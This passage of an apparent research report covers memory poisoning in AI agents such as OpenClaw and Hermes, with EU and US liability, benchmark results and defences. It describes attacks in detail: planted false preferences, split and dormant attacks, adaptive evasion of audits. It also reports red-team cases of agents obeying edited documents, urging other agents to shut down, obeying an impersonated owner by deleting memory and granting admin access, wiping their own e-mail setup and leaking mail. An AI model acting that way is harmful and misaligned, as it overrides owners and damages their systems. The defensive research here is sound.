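If the hire firm had bought its agent from such a company, its loss could qualify on either ground. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if, for example, it harms the product's ability to protect the authenticity or integrity of important data or functions. A false note that makes the agent skip a two-factor check fits that description reasonably well.

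The evidence would be harder to obtain than in an ordinary break-in. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a manufacturer counts as aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The false note at the hire firm preceded the theft by three weeks and looked like the user's own preference. Unless the software had recorded where the note came from, the manufacturer might never have been certain enough for the 24-hour period to start.

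This gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, because a company whose agent records the origin of each memory will discover more attacks that it has to report. A company with few records can more easily remain uncertain whether an attack occurred. From 2027, the Act's design requirements may reduce this problem if authorities expect manufacturers to be able to investigate attacks on their products.

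Manufacturers also depend on operators to tell them what happened. The Act requires manufacturers to provide a contact point that users can reach by means other than automated tools, but it does not require the hire firm to use it. Small businesses cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report.

A patch can stop an agent from saving new false notes without removing the old ones. The 72-hour notification must describe any measures users can take. For an agent, those should include checking what is already in memory.

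### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, provides for compensation, which fines and recalls do not, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, the directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products whether or not they were at fault. A manufacturer could be liable, for example, for failing to supply security updates after the sale.

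The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free agent is therefore in much the same position as under the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that integrates the volunteer's code into its own commercial product can be liable for a defect in that code, so it has a financial reason to test the write path before selling the agent.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless, but the agent's memory would still complicate a claim. The person would have to prove that a defect caused the damage, which may be difficult if the agent acted on a note that the operator has since deleted. A company could also argue that an agent that remembers what it reads is working as intended. Because a directive takes effect through national legislation, a claimant would have to rely on the law of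 a particular member state.

### A firm runs the agent internally

The hire firm runs a copy of the agent for its own work and does not supply it to anyone. Its customers only exchange e-mails with the agent. The firm is therefore neither a manufacturer nor a steward and has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the Commission's draft, a consultant paid to install the free software on the firm's computer would not become a manufacturer either, unless the consultant substantially modified the software.

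The firm's main legal duties concern the people whose details the agent remembers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which would include a note about a named builder's phone number or unpaid bill. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place. Because the firm decides what it uses these details for, it is responsible for them, and it cannot transfer that responsibility to volunteers who have never seen the notes.

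Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. For the hire firm, that risk depends more on what the agent can access than on how advanced it is. An agent that drafts replies from a price list needs fewer precautions than one that stores customers' details and can open their accounts. The firm could reasonably start by removing the agent's ability to reset logins and limiting who can read its memory. Leaving every setting at its default without checking what the defaults were would be harder to defend.

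Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Deleting a line about a customer from the main notes file may not be enough, because the same information could survive in a daily note, a search index, a summary of an old conversation or a skill based on that customer's case. In August 2026, OpenClaw still could not guarantee the removal of every copy.

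The firm would still have to deal with the customer's request. If its software cannot trace the copies, an employee must search for them by hand, and may miss a summary that describes the customer without using their name. Provenance therefore helps with privacy as well as security, because the firm could trace copies of a customer's details with the same kind of record it would use to trace copies of a false note. Operators have a legal reason to prefer agents that can delete data thoroughly.

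The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on how an organisation uses an agent. It exempts some open-source systems, but not those supplied for a use it classes as high-risk. Under Article 25(4), companies that provide high-risk systems must agree in writing with their suppliers on information and technical help. Suppliers who publish their components under an open-source licence are generally exempt, so the maintainer of a free storage library would not have to sign such an agreement.

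Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The hire firm would have this duty only if its agent counted as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the rules for such systems. Keeping logs also helps only if the system produces useful ones.

The two Acts overlap for a company that sells a high-risk agent. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk agent that satisfies that Act's essential requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, provided its manufacturer demonstrates the necessary level of protection in the declaration of conformity. Protection against memory poisoning could therefore count towards both.

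### Reasonable care in the United States

In the United States, the outcome of a dispute over the hire firm's loss would probably depend on whether a party took reasonable precautions against harm that it could foresee. Courts apply this test in negligence cases, and regulators apply a similar one to a company's practices when they act against poor security. Neither test depends on whether the agent's code was free.

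A customer who sued the firm could point out that it let an agent read strangers' e-mail and reset logins, and that it could have removed that power at little cost. The six cyber agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is not binding, but the customer could cite it as evidence of what a careful business would do. The firm might answer that it had no specialist staff and relied on popular software. That argument would be more persuasive if the firm had read the agent's security instructions.

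A claim against the framework's developers would be harder. They could rely on the licence's disclaimer, at least against the firm that accepted it, and argue that the firm chose to connect the agent to its accounts. The claimant could reply that memory poisoning was a documented class of attack and that a safer default would have taken little effort. If that argument succeeded, a court would still have to divide the fault between the developers and the operator.

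The 2023 US cybersecurity strategy resembles the EU's approach in placing responsibility on commercial suppliers, but a strategy document does not create a legal duty. A US court would have to decide what was reasonable from the facts of the case, including what protection the software offered and whether the operator could have used it.

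## How much can be fixed outside the framework

Whether the hire firm could have protected its agent's memory is partly a technical question. If operators can stop memory poisoning with settings and add-on tools, it is fair to expect them to do so. If only a change to the framework would work, its developers have the stronger duty. Several research groups published experiments on this in 2026, with widely varying results.

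### Nine weaknesses and who can repair them

Dash and colleagues attribute memory poisoning to nine weaknesses. Two are in the language model, two in the prompts that govern what it saves, and five in the design of the agent around it. The table adds who could repair each weakness, based on who controls that part.

| Weakness | Level | Who can repair it | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
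| The model does not separate instructions from data, so it may obey a command in a document | Model | Model developer | Choose a more resistant model |
| The model loses track of which source a statement came from | Model | Model developer, with help from the framework author | Choose another model |
| The rules for saving are vague | Prompt | Framework author | Rewrite the rules, if the framework exposes them |
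| The compaction prompt treats all sources alike | Prompt | Framework author | Rewrite the prompt or turn off this kind of saving, if possible |
| Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and storage | System | Framework author | Turn on an approval gate, if there is one |
| Text from all sources shares one context window | System | Framework author | Give agents that read outside text a separate memory |
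| A long hostile document can force a compaction while it is still in the context | System | Framework author | Limit the length of incoming documents |
| Nothing checks a new skill before the agent saves it | System | Framework author | Turn on approval for skills, if there is such a setting |
| The agent treats every run without an error as proof that a skill is sound | System | Framework author | Review skills by hand |

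Framework authors control seven of the nine. Without a programmer, the hire firm can only use existing settings, such as the optional approval gates in Hermes.

Rewriting a prompt takes no programming and can reduce unwanted behaviour. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well written rules restrain OpenClaw. They planted in its memory a harmless habit of adding a short review of risks to its documents, and the agent followed it in 14 of 30 tasks. This fell to 4 when the memory also contained a policy against unrequested additions, and to zero when the user's own request ruled the habit out. But somebody has to foresee the unwanted behaviour to write a rule against it, and the agent may ignore the rule anyway.

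### Two frameworks running the same model

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each attack case, the agent handles an ordinary request that involves hostile text, such as an e-mail to summarise. A second language model then searches the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it finds one, the researchers open a new session, make a related request and check whether the response reflects the instruction. They ran OpenClaw and Hermes on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the default prompts and memory settings.

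On average, 34.25% of attacks on OpenClaw and 66.67% of those on Hermes succeeded in writing to memory. The false entry then influenced the later session in 17.40% of the successful writes for OpenClaw and 64.70% for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attacks that changed the agent's behaviour, which the table shows for the five attack classes that both agents share.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence | Hermes: both |
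|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a likely reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False statement presented as an ordinary fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
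| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |

With the classes weighted equally, about 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 44% of attacks on Hermes passed both steps. Hermes also faced a sixth class, planted skills, with a combined rate of 36%. The tested version of OpenClaw did not create skills from experience.

Both agents ran the same model, so the difference between them must come mainly from the frameworks and their defaults. Dash and colleagues blame several design choices in Hermes. Its saving policy is permissive, and hostile text can easily fill its small notes file and trigger a consolidation. Those notes load in every session, so a false entry can take effect without a search. OpenClaw saved less and, by their account, checked its memory only when the agent called a search tool. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, the file of lasting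 facts loads at the start of a session, so this protection would cover only entries stored elsewhere.

These explanations are plausible but untested, because the researchers did not change one design choice at a time. They also did not measure how useful each agent's memory was. Designers let agents save and recall freely to help them do better on long tasks, but Dash and colleagues conclude that this also makes the agents easier to poison. The design choices that gave OpenClaw its lower rates may therefore also have made it forget things its users wanted it to keep.

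The benchmark was also limited to one model. For e-mail, Slack and web pages, the researchers placed the hostile text in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A real web page carries no such warning, so attacks might succeed more often in practice, though an attacker would also have to get the agent to open the page.

### Scanning what comes in

An operator can run a detector on incoming text without touching the framework. Dash and colleagues tested four of other researchers' tools against prompt injection. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as a guard, did best, catching 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard raised even fewer false alarms but caught only 38.33% of the attacks. CommandSans caught 52.33% but flagged 45% of harmless texts, and DataFilter flagged a larger share of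 harmless texts (53.33%) than of attacks (23%).

The hire firm could tolerate a false alarm rate of 1%. If its agent read 200 messages and pages a day, PromptArmor would wrongly flag about two of them and CommandSans about 90. But PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or patterns and only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.6%. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection rate to 47.67% but also caused more false alarms. Dash and colleagues infer that the problem is structural, because a plausible false fact contains no pattern for a detector to find.

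Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested two of the same tools on hostile e-mails and calendar invitations in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. DataFilter caught none of them. PromptArmor, this time with GPT-5.4-mini as the guard, caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts. The two studies' results are close for commands but far apart for ordinary-looking text, probably because the studies used different guard models and attacks. An operator can't rely on either study's average, because the attacker chooses the wording.

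### Checking what the agent saves

A check made when a note is saved can examine the note itself, whatever the page looked like. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such checks with 1,227 manually reviewed attack cases, across ten language models and three ways of organising memory. The false content came from users, tools or other agents, and the attacks had three levels of difficulty. A direct attack puts the whole falsehood in one entry. A split attack spreads it over several entries that look harmless separately. In a dormant attack, the entry has no effect until a particular task comes up.

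The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's later response matched the attacker's aim, and its accuracy on the same tasks without an attack.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Language model as judge before saving | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
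| Several defences combined | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 61.28% |

The consistency check almost eliminated direct attacks but left more than a fifth of split attacks effective. To explain this, Gao and colleagues removed memories and compared the agent's responses. Let r be the response with all the retrieved memories and r_{-i} the response without memory i. The effect of that memory is Δ_i = d(r, r_{-i}), where d measures how much the two responses differ. For a pair of memories, they calculated

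Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − d(r, r_{-ij}).

If an attack needs both memories, removing either one stops it. The effects of removing each one separately then add up to more than the effect of removing both, so Ω is positive. Ω averaged 0.176 for split attacks. A check that examines each entry alone cannot detect such a combination. For example, the hire firm's agent might read on one page that regular customers have a fast track, and in an e-mail a week later that the fast track needs no code.

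Split attacks work only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together. With write-time checks in place, the agent failed to do so in 38.59% of cases. When it did, the attack changed the response 83.6% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also think write-time checks miss dormant attacks, but their evidence for this is weaker. One of their examples is an instruction to send a copy of every month-end financial report to an outside address. It does nothing for weeks, but a careful reviewer could object to it on the day the agent saves it. The consistency check reduced successful dormant attacks by 64% and split attacks by 56%, so dormant attacks were not harder to stop in relative terms.

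The attackers in that benchmark did not adapt to the defence. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who does. This attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory, and disguises false records as plain facts. One test compared nine tools that audit records one by one. Three raised no false alarms on 60 harmless records but caught at most 3.3% of the hostile ones, although two of the three had caught about 68% of the records from an older attack. The other six caught between 40% and 100% of the hostile records but also flagged between 20% and 100% of the harmless ones. Another defence, which compares memories with one another after the agent retrieves them, caught 75.6% of hostile records with a false alarm rate of 44.9%.

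These results are much worse than those of Gao and colleagues, partly because the attacker designed the records to pass an audit. The measures also differ, since one study counts corrupted responses and the other counts detected records. Still, a check that does well on a fixed set of attacks may fail soon after attackers learn how it works.

The attack that Chen and colleagues studied also depends on a shared memory. An operator should be able to block it by giving each user a separate memory, without having to detect hostile records. Chen and colleagues did not test this or other system-level defences, such as access control and provenance. Separate memories would not have protected the hire firm, though, because its own employee's agent read the hostile page.

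### What protection costs in useful memory

A defence has to keep hostile messages out of an agent's memory while still letting it save the notes that people want. Torres and colleagues tested both on five memory systems and four language models. They first gave each agent a simulated office week of 32 e-mails and calendar events, including changed deadlines and meeting times. They then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each. Without a defence, the agents saved about 98% of the hostile messages, and about 60% of the attacks changed what the agents did later.

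The write rate is far higher than in MPBench. Most of these systems save nearly everything they process, whereas OpenClaw and Hermes select.

The defence that Torres and colleagues built has a policy for saving and a screen for retrieved memories. They compared three versions of the policy. In the middle one, a language model scores each candidate note, and a formula then calculates its vulnerability:

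V = t × (1 − o),

where t depends on the type of note and o on how well the source is known. The policy rejects a note if V is 0.6 or more. An instruction has a t of 1, so one from an untrusted e-mail, with an o of 0.2, scores 0.8 and fails. But a preference has a t of only 0.5, which means that V can never exceed 0.5. The hire firm's false preference would have passed this part of the policy whatever its source, and so would a false bank account number classed as a fact, for which t is 0. Both notes would still have had to score well enough on a separate formula for usefulness and trust.

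The strictest version closes this gap by checking directly whether a note could cause harm and rejecting it if the potential harm is too great. It admitted about 15% of the hostile notes on three of the four models, but 77% on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen cut the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish to below 12% on the three stronger models and to 20% on Llama.

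Most combinations lost little usefulness. In one of the five memory systems, a standard score for the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another system, which learns from past attempts, lost more usefulness as the policy became stricter. Llama also rejected many harmless notes under the most lenient policy. A small firm that runs a small model on its own computer, to save money or keep data private, could therefore get less protection and a worse memory.

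Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their formulas by intuition, built their own test of usefulness, and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it. Their results are encouraging but are probably a best case.

A defence can also wrongly withhold memories without measurably lowering accuracy. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four simple defences on five long, harmless conversations, with 255 questions about them. None detectably reduced accuracy, and all four together increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 4.5%. But a filter that judged memories at retrieval withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. An audit of 50 withheld memories found good grounds for withholding only two. Most of the mistakes did no harm because the question did not depend on the missing memory.

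The filter received each memory as a short fragment, without the question or the conversation it came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, though nobody has tested this yet. An operator could add such a filter, but could give it the original conversation only if the framework had kept a link to that conversation. Results from different experiments are also hard to compare. An earlier version of this study, for example, attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the filter, but about two-thirds of that loss came from an accidental change of language model.

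Some designs openly accept a less useful memory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026) proposes that only short, structured entries with little authority should load automatically. It acknowledges that this may make free-form memory less expressive and describes the trade-off as intentional. But making memory less useful doesn't always make it safer. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the filter for improbable wording cut ordinary accuracy by a third and still let most attacks through.

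### Remembering a claim without acting on it

Ma and colleagues propose a different defence, in which the agent may remember an outside claim but not act on it until it has been compared with something more reliable. They divide the memory into three zones, which hold fixed rules from the user, trusted working notes, and unverified claims with their sources. They also divide the agent into four roles. An observer reads outside material and can write only to the unverified zone. A gatekeeper compares each claim with the rules and the trusted notes, and promotes those that pass. A planner and an executor do the user's work without reading the unverified zone.

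The tests covered four scenarios, including secretly copying an outsider into e-mails and steering the agent to a false marketplace listing. Across four language models, 372 of 480 attacks succeeded against ordinary OpenClaw. With the zones, 6 succeeded, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458 trials. On one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Ma and colleagues also tried four defences by other researchers. Depending on the defence, 60 to 97 of 120 attacks succeeded, compared with 97 with no defence and none with the zones.

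The zones required no change to OpenClaw's code. A start-up program gave each role its own instructions and list of permitted tools. This is the best evidence so far that someone other than the framework's developers can prevent most memory poisoning. It doesn't show that an ordinary operator can, because although the researchers have published their code, somebody would have to package it, keep it working as OpenClaw changes and explain it to a firm with no IT staff.

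The comparison step matters as much as the zones. When Ma and colleagues removed that step, the gatekeeper promoted the attacker's claim in 46 of 60 trials, although few of these attacks succeeded. They also tested two strategies that an attacker who knows the design might use, including supplying false evidence of approval. Neither worked in any of 30 trials, but both were tested in the same e-mail scenario. Only instructions and tools separate the roles, not the operating system, so the tests do not show whether an attacker who took over one role could break out of it.

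In Ma and colleagues' tests, 78% of attacks on ordinary OpenClaw succeeded, compared with about 5% in MPBench. The two studies used different models. Ma and colleagues also used scenarios involving information that an assistant would have good reason to remember, such as a new e-mail routing rule, and their attacks relied on files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The low MPBench figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how safe OpenClaw is in an office.

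Any defence that depends on sources has to record them before the agent summarises a page in its own words. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes this summarising as laundering the page's origin. Keyword filters are a poor substitute for a record of the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) includes one as a baseline that blocks risky text unless the note also contains a phrase such as "confirmed by the user", which an attacker could write. The paper's proposed design keeps the source with each memory and checks it again before the agent acts.

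The work of securing memory could eventually move below the framework. *ClawMMU* (2026) proposes making memory protection independent of individual applications, as it is in operating systems, where a program cannot opt out of the rules. Its attack tests have not yet been run.

### What the hire firm could and could not do

The firm could have used configuration alone to choose a framework that saves little to memory, turn on an approval gate, separate the memory of an agent that reads web pages from that of one that handles accounts, and remove the ability to reset logins. The last two measures are more dependable than any detector in these experiments because they do not require anyone to recognise a hostile note. Approval is harder to judge because none of the experiments measured how well people review an agent's notes.

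It takes new code to record where each note came from, check it before storage and keep unverified claims away from decisions. That code can sit outside the framework, as the zones do. For a popular framework, though, building it in once would probably take less work than having each firm find, install and maintain an add-on.

Neither configuration nor code can yet determine whether a plausible new fact is true. Suppose a supplier e-mails the hire firm to say its bank details have changed. The message may be genuine, but the agent's memory can't confirm it because the details are new. A strict system would leave the claim unverified and keep using the old account, which might be closed, while a lenient one might pay a thief. Someone at the firm would have to phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the e-mail.

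## What operators and maintainers do in practice

A rule that someone must phone the supplier protects the hire firm only if an employee makes the call, and the other remedies also depend on people acting. OpenClaw's maintainers rely on operators to read the guidance and tighten their settings, while supporters of safe defaults rely on maintainers to find the time to build them. Internet scans, an experiment with live agents and two studies of security advisories give some idea of how much operators and maintainers do this, although most of the evidence is about access to agents, not their memory.

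### Gateways open to the internet

OpenClaw's documentation recommends that people who run the agent on a remote machine connect to it through an encrypted tunnel rather than expose its gateway directly to the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that a search of the public internet on 31 January 2026 for pages with the title of the agent's control panel found 21,639, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. Most of these gateways required a token, a secret value that works like a password, so a visitor without one could reach the control panel's address but not use the agent.

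Fewer operators had left out authentication altogether. HKU's security alert *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* reports more than 900. It calls the software Clawdbot, a name the project dropped on 27 January, so the count probably dates from about the same time. If it does, roughly one exposed gateway in 24 had no authentication, though the two counts may have used different methods.

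SecurityScorecard, a security ratings company, found more exposed gateways in early February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the company linked 549 of them to earlier breaches. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), 12,812 of the gateways had flaws that would let an outsider run programs on the machine. Such an intruder could edit the agent's memory files directly.

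Both outlets say 63% of the deployments were vulnerable, whereas SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The lower figure may cover only the flaws that let outsiders run programs, since the 12,812 instances with such flaws are about 32% of the total in the press reports. The company also observes that exposure to a flaw usually falls after the first scan as people install the fix, but that exposure rose with OpenClaw because new users arrived faster than existing ones secured their machines.

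CyberDesserts (2026) reports in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* that exposure later fell sharply from its February peak. But *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites reports from the same weeks with a count about eight times higher. Penligent, a security vendor, explains that "exposed" can refer to an internet address, a recognisable page, a port that answers, a panel without strong access controls or a version with a known flaw.

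| Date in 2026 | What was counted | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably January | Gateways without authentication | More than 900 | HKU |
| 31 January | Control panels found by page title | 21,639 | Censys |
| Early February | Exposed instances, at 28,663 internet addresses | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 31 March | Instances that answered a probe | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| Late March | Internet-facing instances | More than 500,000 | *ASTELD* |

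These figures don't show what share of operators expose their agents, because nobody knows how many copies are running. Censys could not count installations that their owners reach through a protective tunnel, and it cautions that its coverage of cloud providers is uneven. A search for OpenClaw's page title would also miss vector databases that operators of other agents had left open.

Scans of this kind also don't show what an agent has stored in its memory. The hire firm's agent runs on an office computer and probably wouldn't appear in any of them. By this measure the firm is a careful operator, but its agent still saved the false note.

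### Whether the default or the operator is to blame

The scans would count strongly against operators if every one of them had switched off a protection, but the sources disagree about whether OpenClaw is protected by default. Censys says it accepts only local connections, while SiliconANGLE says a new installation listens on every network the machine is connected to. Both may be describing real installations, since container images are the exception to OpenClaw's local default.

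*ASTELD* attributes the exposure to faulty container settings, cloud hosting and deliberate choice. An operator who opened an ordinary installation to the internet changed the default, but one who installed the container image and left it alone did not. No scan distinguishes the two groups, so neither side of the argument can cite the full count of exposed installations as evidence.

Operators who kept the gateway local were not entirely safe. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that the gateway did not apply strict authentication to connections from its own machine. It also describes a flaw in which a malicious link made the victim's browser send the agent's access token to an attacker. Operators could not have prevented this through network settings, and only the project could fix the flaw.

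Reports of security failures show a similar mixture of causes. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts failures reported by OpenClaw's users and others into standard classes of weakness. Access problems make up 35.3% of the weaknesses it identifies. These include exposed gateways, which the operator may have caused, and permissive defaults, which the project sets. One user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it then sent messages on Instagram without permission. Such reports show what goes wrong but not how often, since people seldom write about an agent that works properly.

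Attackers have noticed these agents too. The SANS Internet Storm Center runs decoy systems that record what intruders look for. Between 10 March and 13 April 2026, one of them logged 52 queries that mentioned AI products such as OpenClaw. That is a small number from a single decoy, and it doesn't show that any attacks succeeded.

Even with these doubts, the scans weaken the case for relying on operators. Keeping a gateway off the internet takes a single decision, which the documentation explains. Operators who fail to do that are unlikely to be diligent about reviewing an agent's notes, a recurring task that needs judgement. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) names insecure configuration and flaws in the framework as the main routes to attacks on the system. Its intended readers have no technical training, but under OpenClaw's trust model they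 have the same duties as a professional administrator.

### Two weeks with six live agents

An experiment from early 2026, reported in *Agents of Chaos*, shows what can happen in such installations. Researchers ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with e-mail accounts, persistent memory and access to shared Discord servers. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

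The team gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line and let them change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Setup took a lot of work because the researchers had to install missing software by hand and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The hire firm's employee could hardly be expected to audit an installation that specialists found this hard to set up.

In the case most relevant to memory, a researcher who did not own the agent persuaded it to help write an apparently useful "constitution" for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with rules for the agent's behaviour. When the researcher reminded the agent to check the date, it tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them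 as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

A check on new memories would probably have passed this entry, since the agent saved only a link to a document that was harmless at the time. Someone added the hostile text to the document later, and it never entered the memory file, so an owner who read the file every morning would have seen the same line each time. To stop the attack, somebody would have had to check the document whenever the agent opened it, or keep the agent from taking instructions from a page that strangers could edit.

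Another researcher impersonated an agent's owner by changing their own Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where the agent had already refused the researcher's requests, it detected that the account was the same and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel under the owner's name. The agent had no record there of the earlier refusal and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations, and gave the researcher administrative access.

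Isolating conversations from each other is a standard way to contain a poisoned memory, but here it also kept a useful warning out of the conversation where it was needed. A framework could avoid this by storing facts about accounts, such as which one belongs to the owner, separately from ordinary memories and loading those facts into every conversation.

Outsiders could also make agents remember too much or too little. At one researcher's request, two agents each kept a file on their conversations with the researcher, and the files grew with every exchange. The same researcher then sent about ten e-mails with large attachments, which filled the mail server until it stopped working. The owner received no warning about the storage.

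In another case, an agent had published a researcher's name without consent. The researcher rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate, and the agent went on to delete names, e-mail addresses and descriptions of people's work from its memory, though not the whole file. The researcher had no authority over the agent but still decided part of what it would remember, until its owner stepped in and the agent obeyed him at once.

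The agents also gave away information. After a stranger claimed to be in a hurry, one agent gave them a list of 124 e-mails, then the full text of nine messages unrelated to that person.

The agents refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text or in an image, to forge the sender of an e-mail, or to alter stored messages by bypassing the mail program. One agent's warning about a suspicious request led a second agent to adopt a stricter rule. The attacks that succeeded mostly used ordinary conversation, with claims about identity, urgency or blame, wording that detectors tend to miss.

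*Agents of Chaos* was designed to show that these failures can happen and does not report how often they do. Its agents had more freedom than a cautious operator would allow and ran on early versions of OpenClaw. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a loosely configured agent may do, but not of how a typical office agent behaves.

### Who answers for what the agents did

In another case, a researcher told an agent a secret by e-mail and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting e-mail, so after further pressure it wiped its own e-mail set-up. Its owner lost the use of the account and had to set it up again, but the message stayed in the mailbox on the provider's server.

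*Agents of Chaos* lists five parties that might have been at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the framework's developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model. It does not choose between them. It asks builders and deployers to at least state what human oversight exists, what it can achieve, and which failures remain.

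OpenClaw's maintainers could answer that most of these results are expected. Under their policy, everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, and the researchers had invited attackers who could message the agents freely. On that reading, the owners broke the one condition that the software's security depends on.

The researchers' findings suggest a different answer. They argue that current agents cannot reliably tell the people they serve from the people they merely talk to, and call this one of the most urgent open problems in the field. The hire firm could not keep outsiders away from its agent either, because the agent reads customers' e-mail.

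Responsibility is easier to assign in the impersonation case than in the others. The researchers suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord account number into the agent's standing instructions. An owner who knew of the danger could do this in a minute, but few would think of it. The framework could record the number when the owner first connects the account, so if the duty belongs to whoever can most easily prevent the harm, it should fall on the framework's maintainers. The secret e-mail has no comparable fix, because the agent had to judge what its owner would have wanted.

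### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

OpenClaw's maintainers have had many security flaws to fix. Suwansathit and colleagues collected the 470 security advisories filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April 2026, an average of about six a day. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the first group.

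| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates callers and routes messages | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | Connect the agent to services such as Telegram | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command approval | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | Handle files, web browsing and commands | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Confines the agent to a closed-off environment | 39 | 8.3% |
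| Plugins and skills | Add abilities written by others | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | Include links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The classification has no category for memory. The closest is the context window, which includes an advisory about names of linked resources that OpenClaw displayed as the agent's memory. The small share of advisories in that category is weak evidence that the memory is secure, because since February the project has declined reports about hostile content in memory files.

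The maintainers were able to repair many flaws quickly, and in one case they patched three separate ways around the command list within three days. But a project that receives six advisories a day has little time to redesign its agent's memory. Suwansathit and colleagues don't report how long each repair took, so it is unclear whether the maintainers were keeping up.

Many of the flaws arose because contributors separately wrote each of OpenClaw's connections to 15 chat platforms. Thirteen advisories describe the same error, in which the software recognised senders by names they could change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen. Operators could not have added that check through the settings.

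The sandbox had a similar weakness. OpenClaw passed its settings to the container software without checking them, so a bad configuration could give a sandboxed agent access to the rest of the machine. The maintainers blocked dangerous settings in a change that added 691 lines and removed six. Before that change, an operator who followed the advice to use a sandbox might have had much less protection than they thought.

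### When intended behaviour becomes a flaw

The disagreement over who counts as a trusted sender has already changed OpenClaw's code. Its Telegram connection let operators approve senders by username. The developers had written an automated test to check that messages from approved usernames got through, and the software passed.

There was a reasonable case for this design, since operators know their colleagues' usernames but seldom know the long numbers that Telegram assigns to accounts. The developers had also accepted display names in the integration with Nextcloud Talk, another chat service, apparently for convenience.

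Suwansathit and colleagues argue against identifying approved users by names that can change. If a Telegram user gives up a username, whoever claims it next inherits the old owner's access to the agent. On Nextcloud Talk, any user could gain access immediately by changing their display name to that of an approved person.

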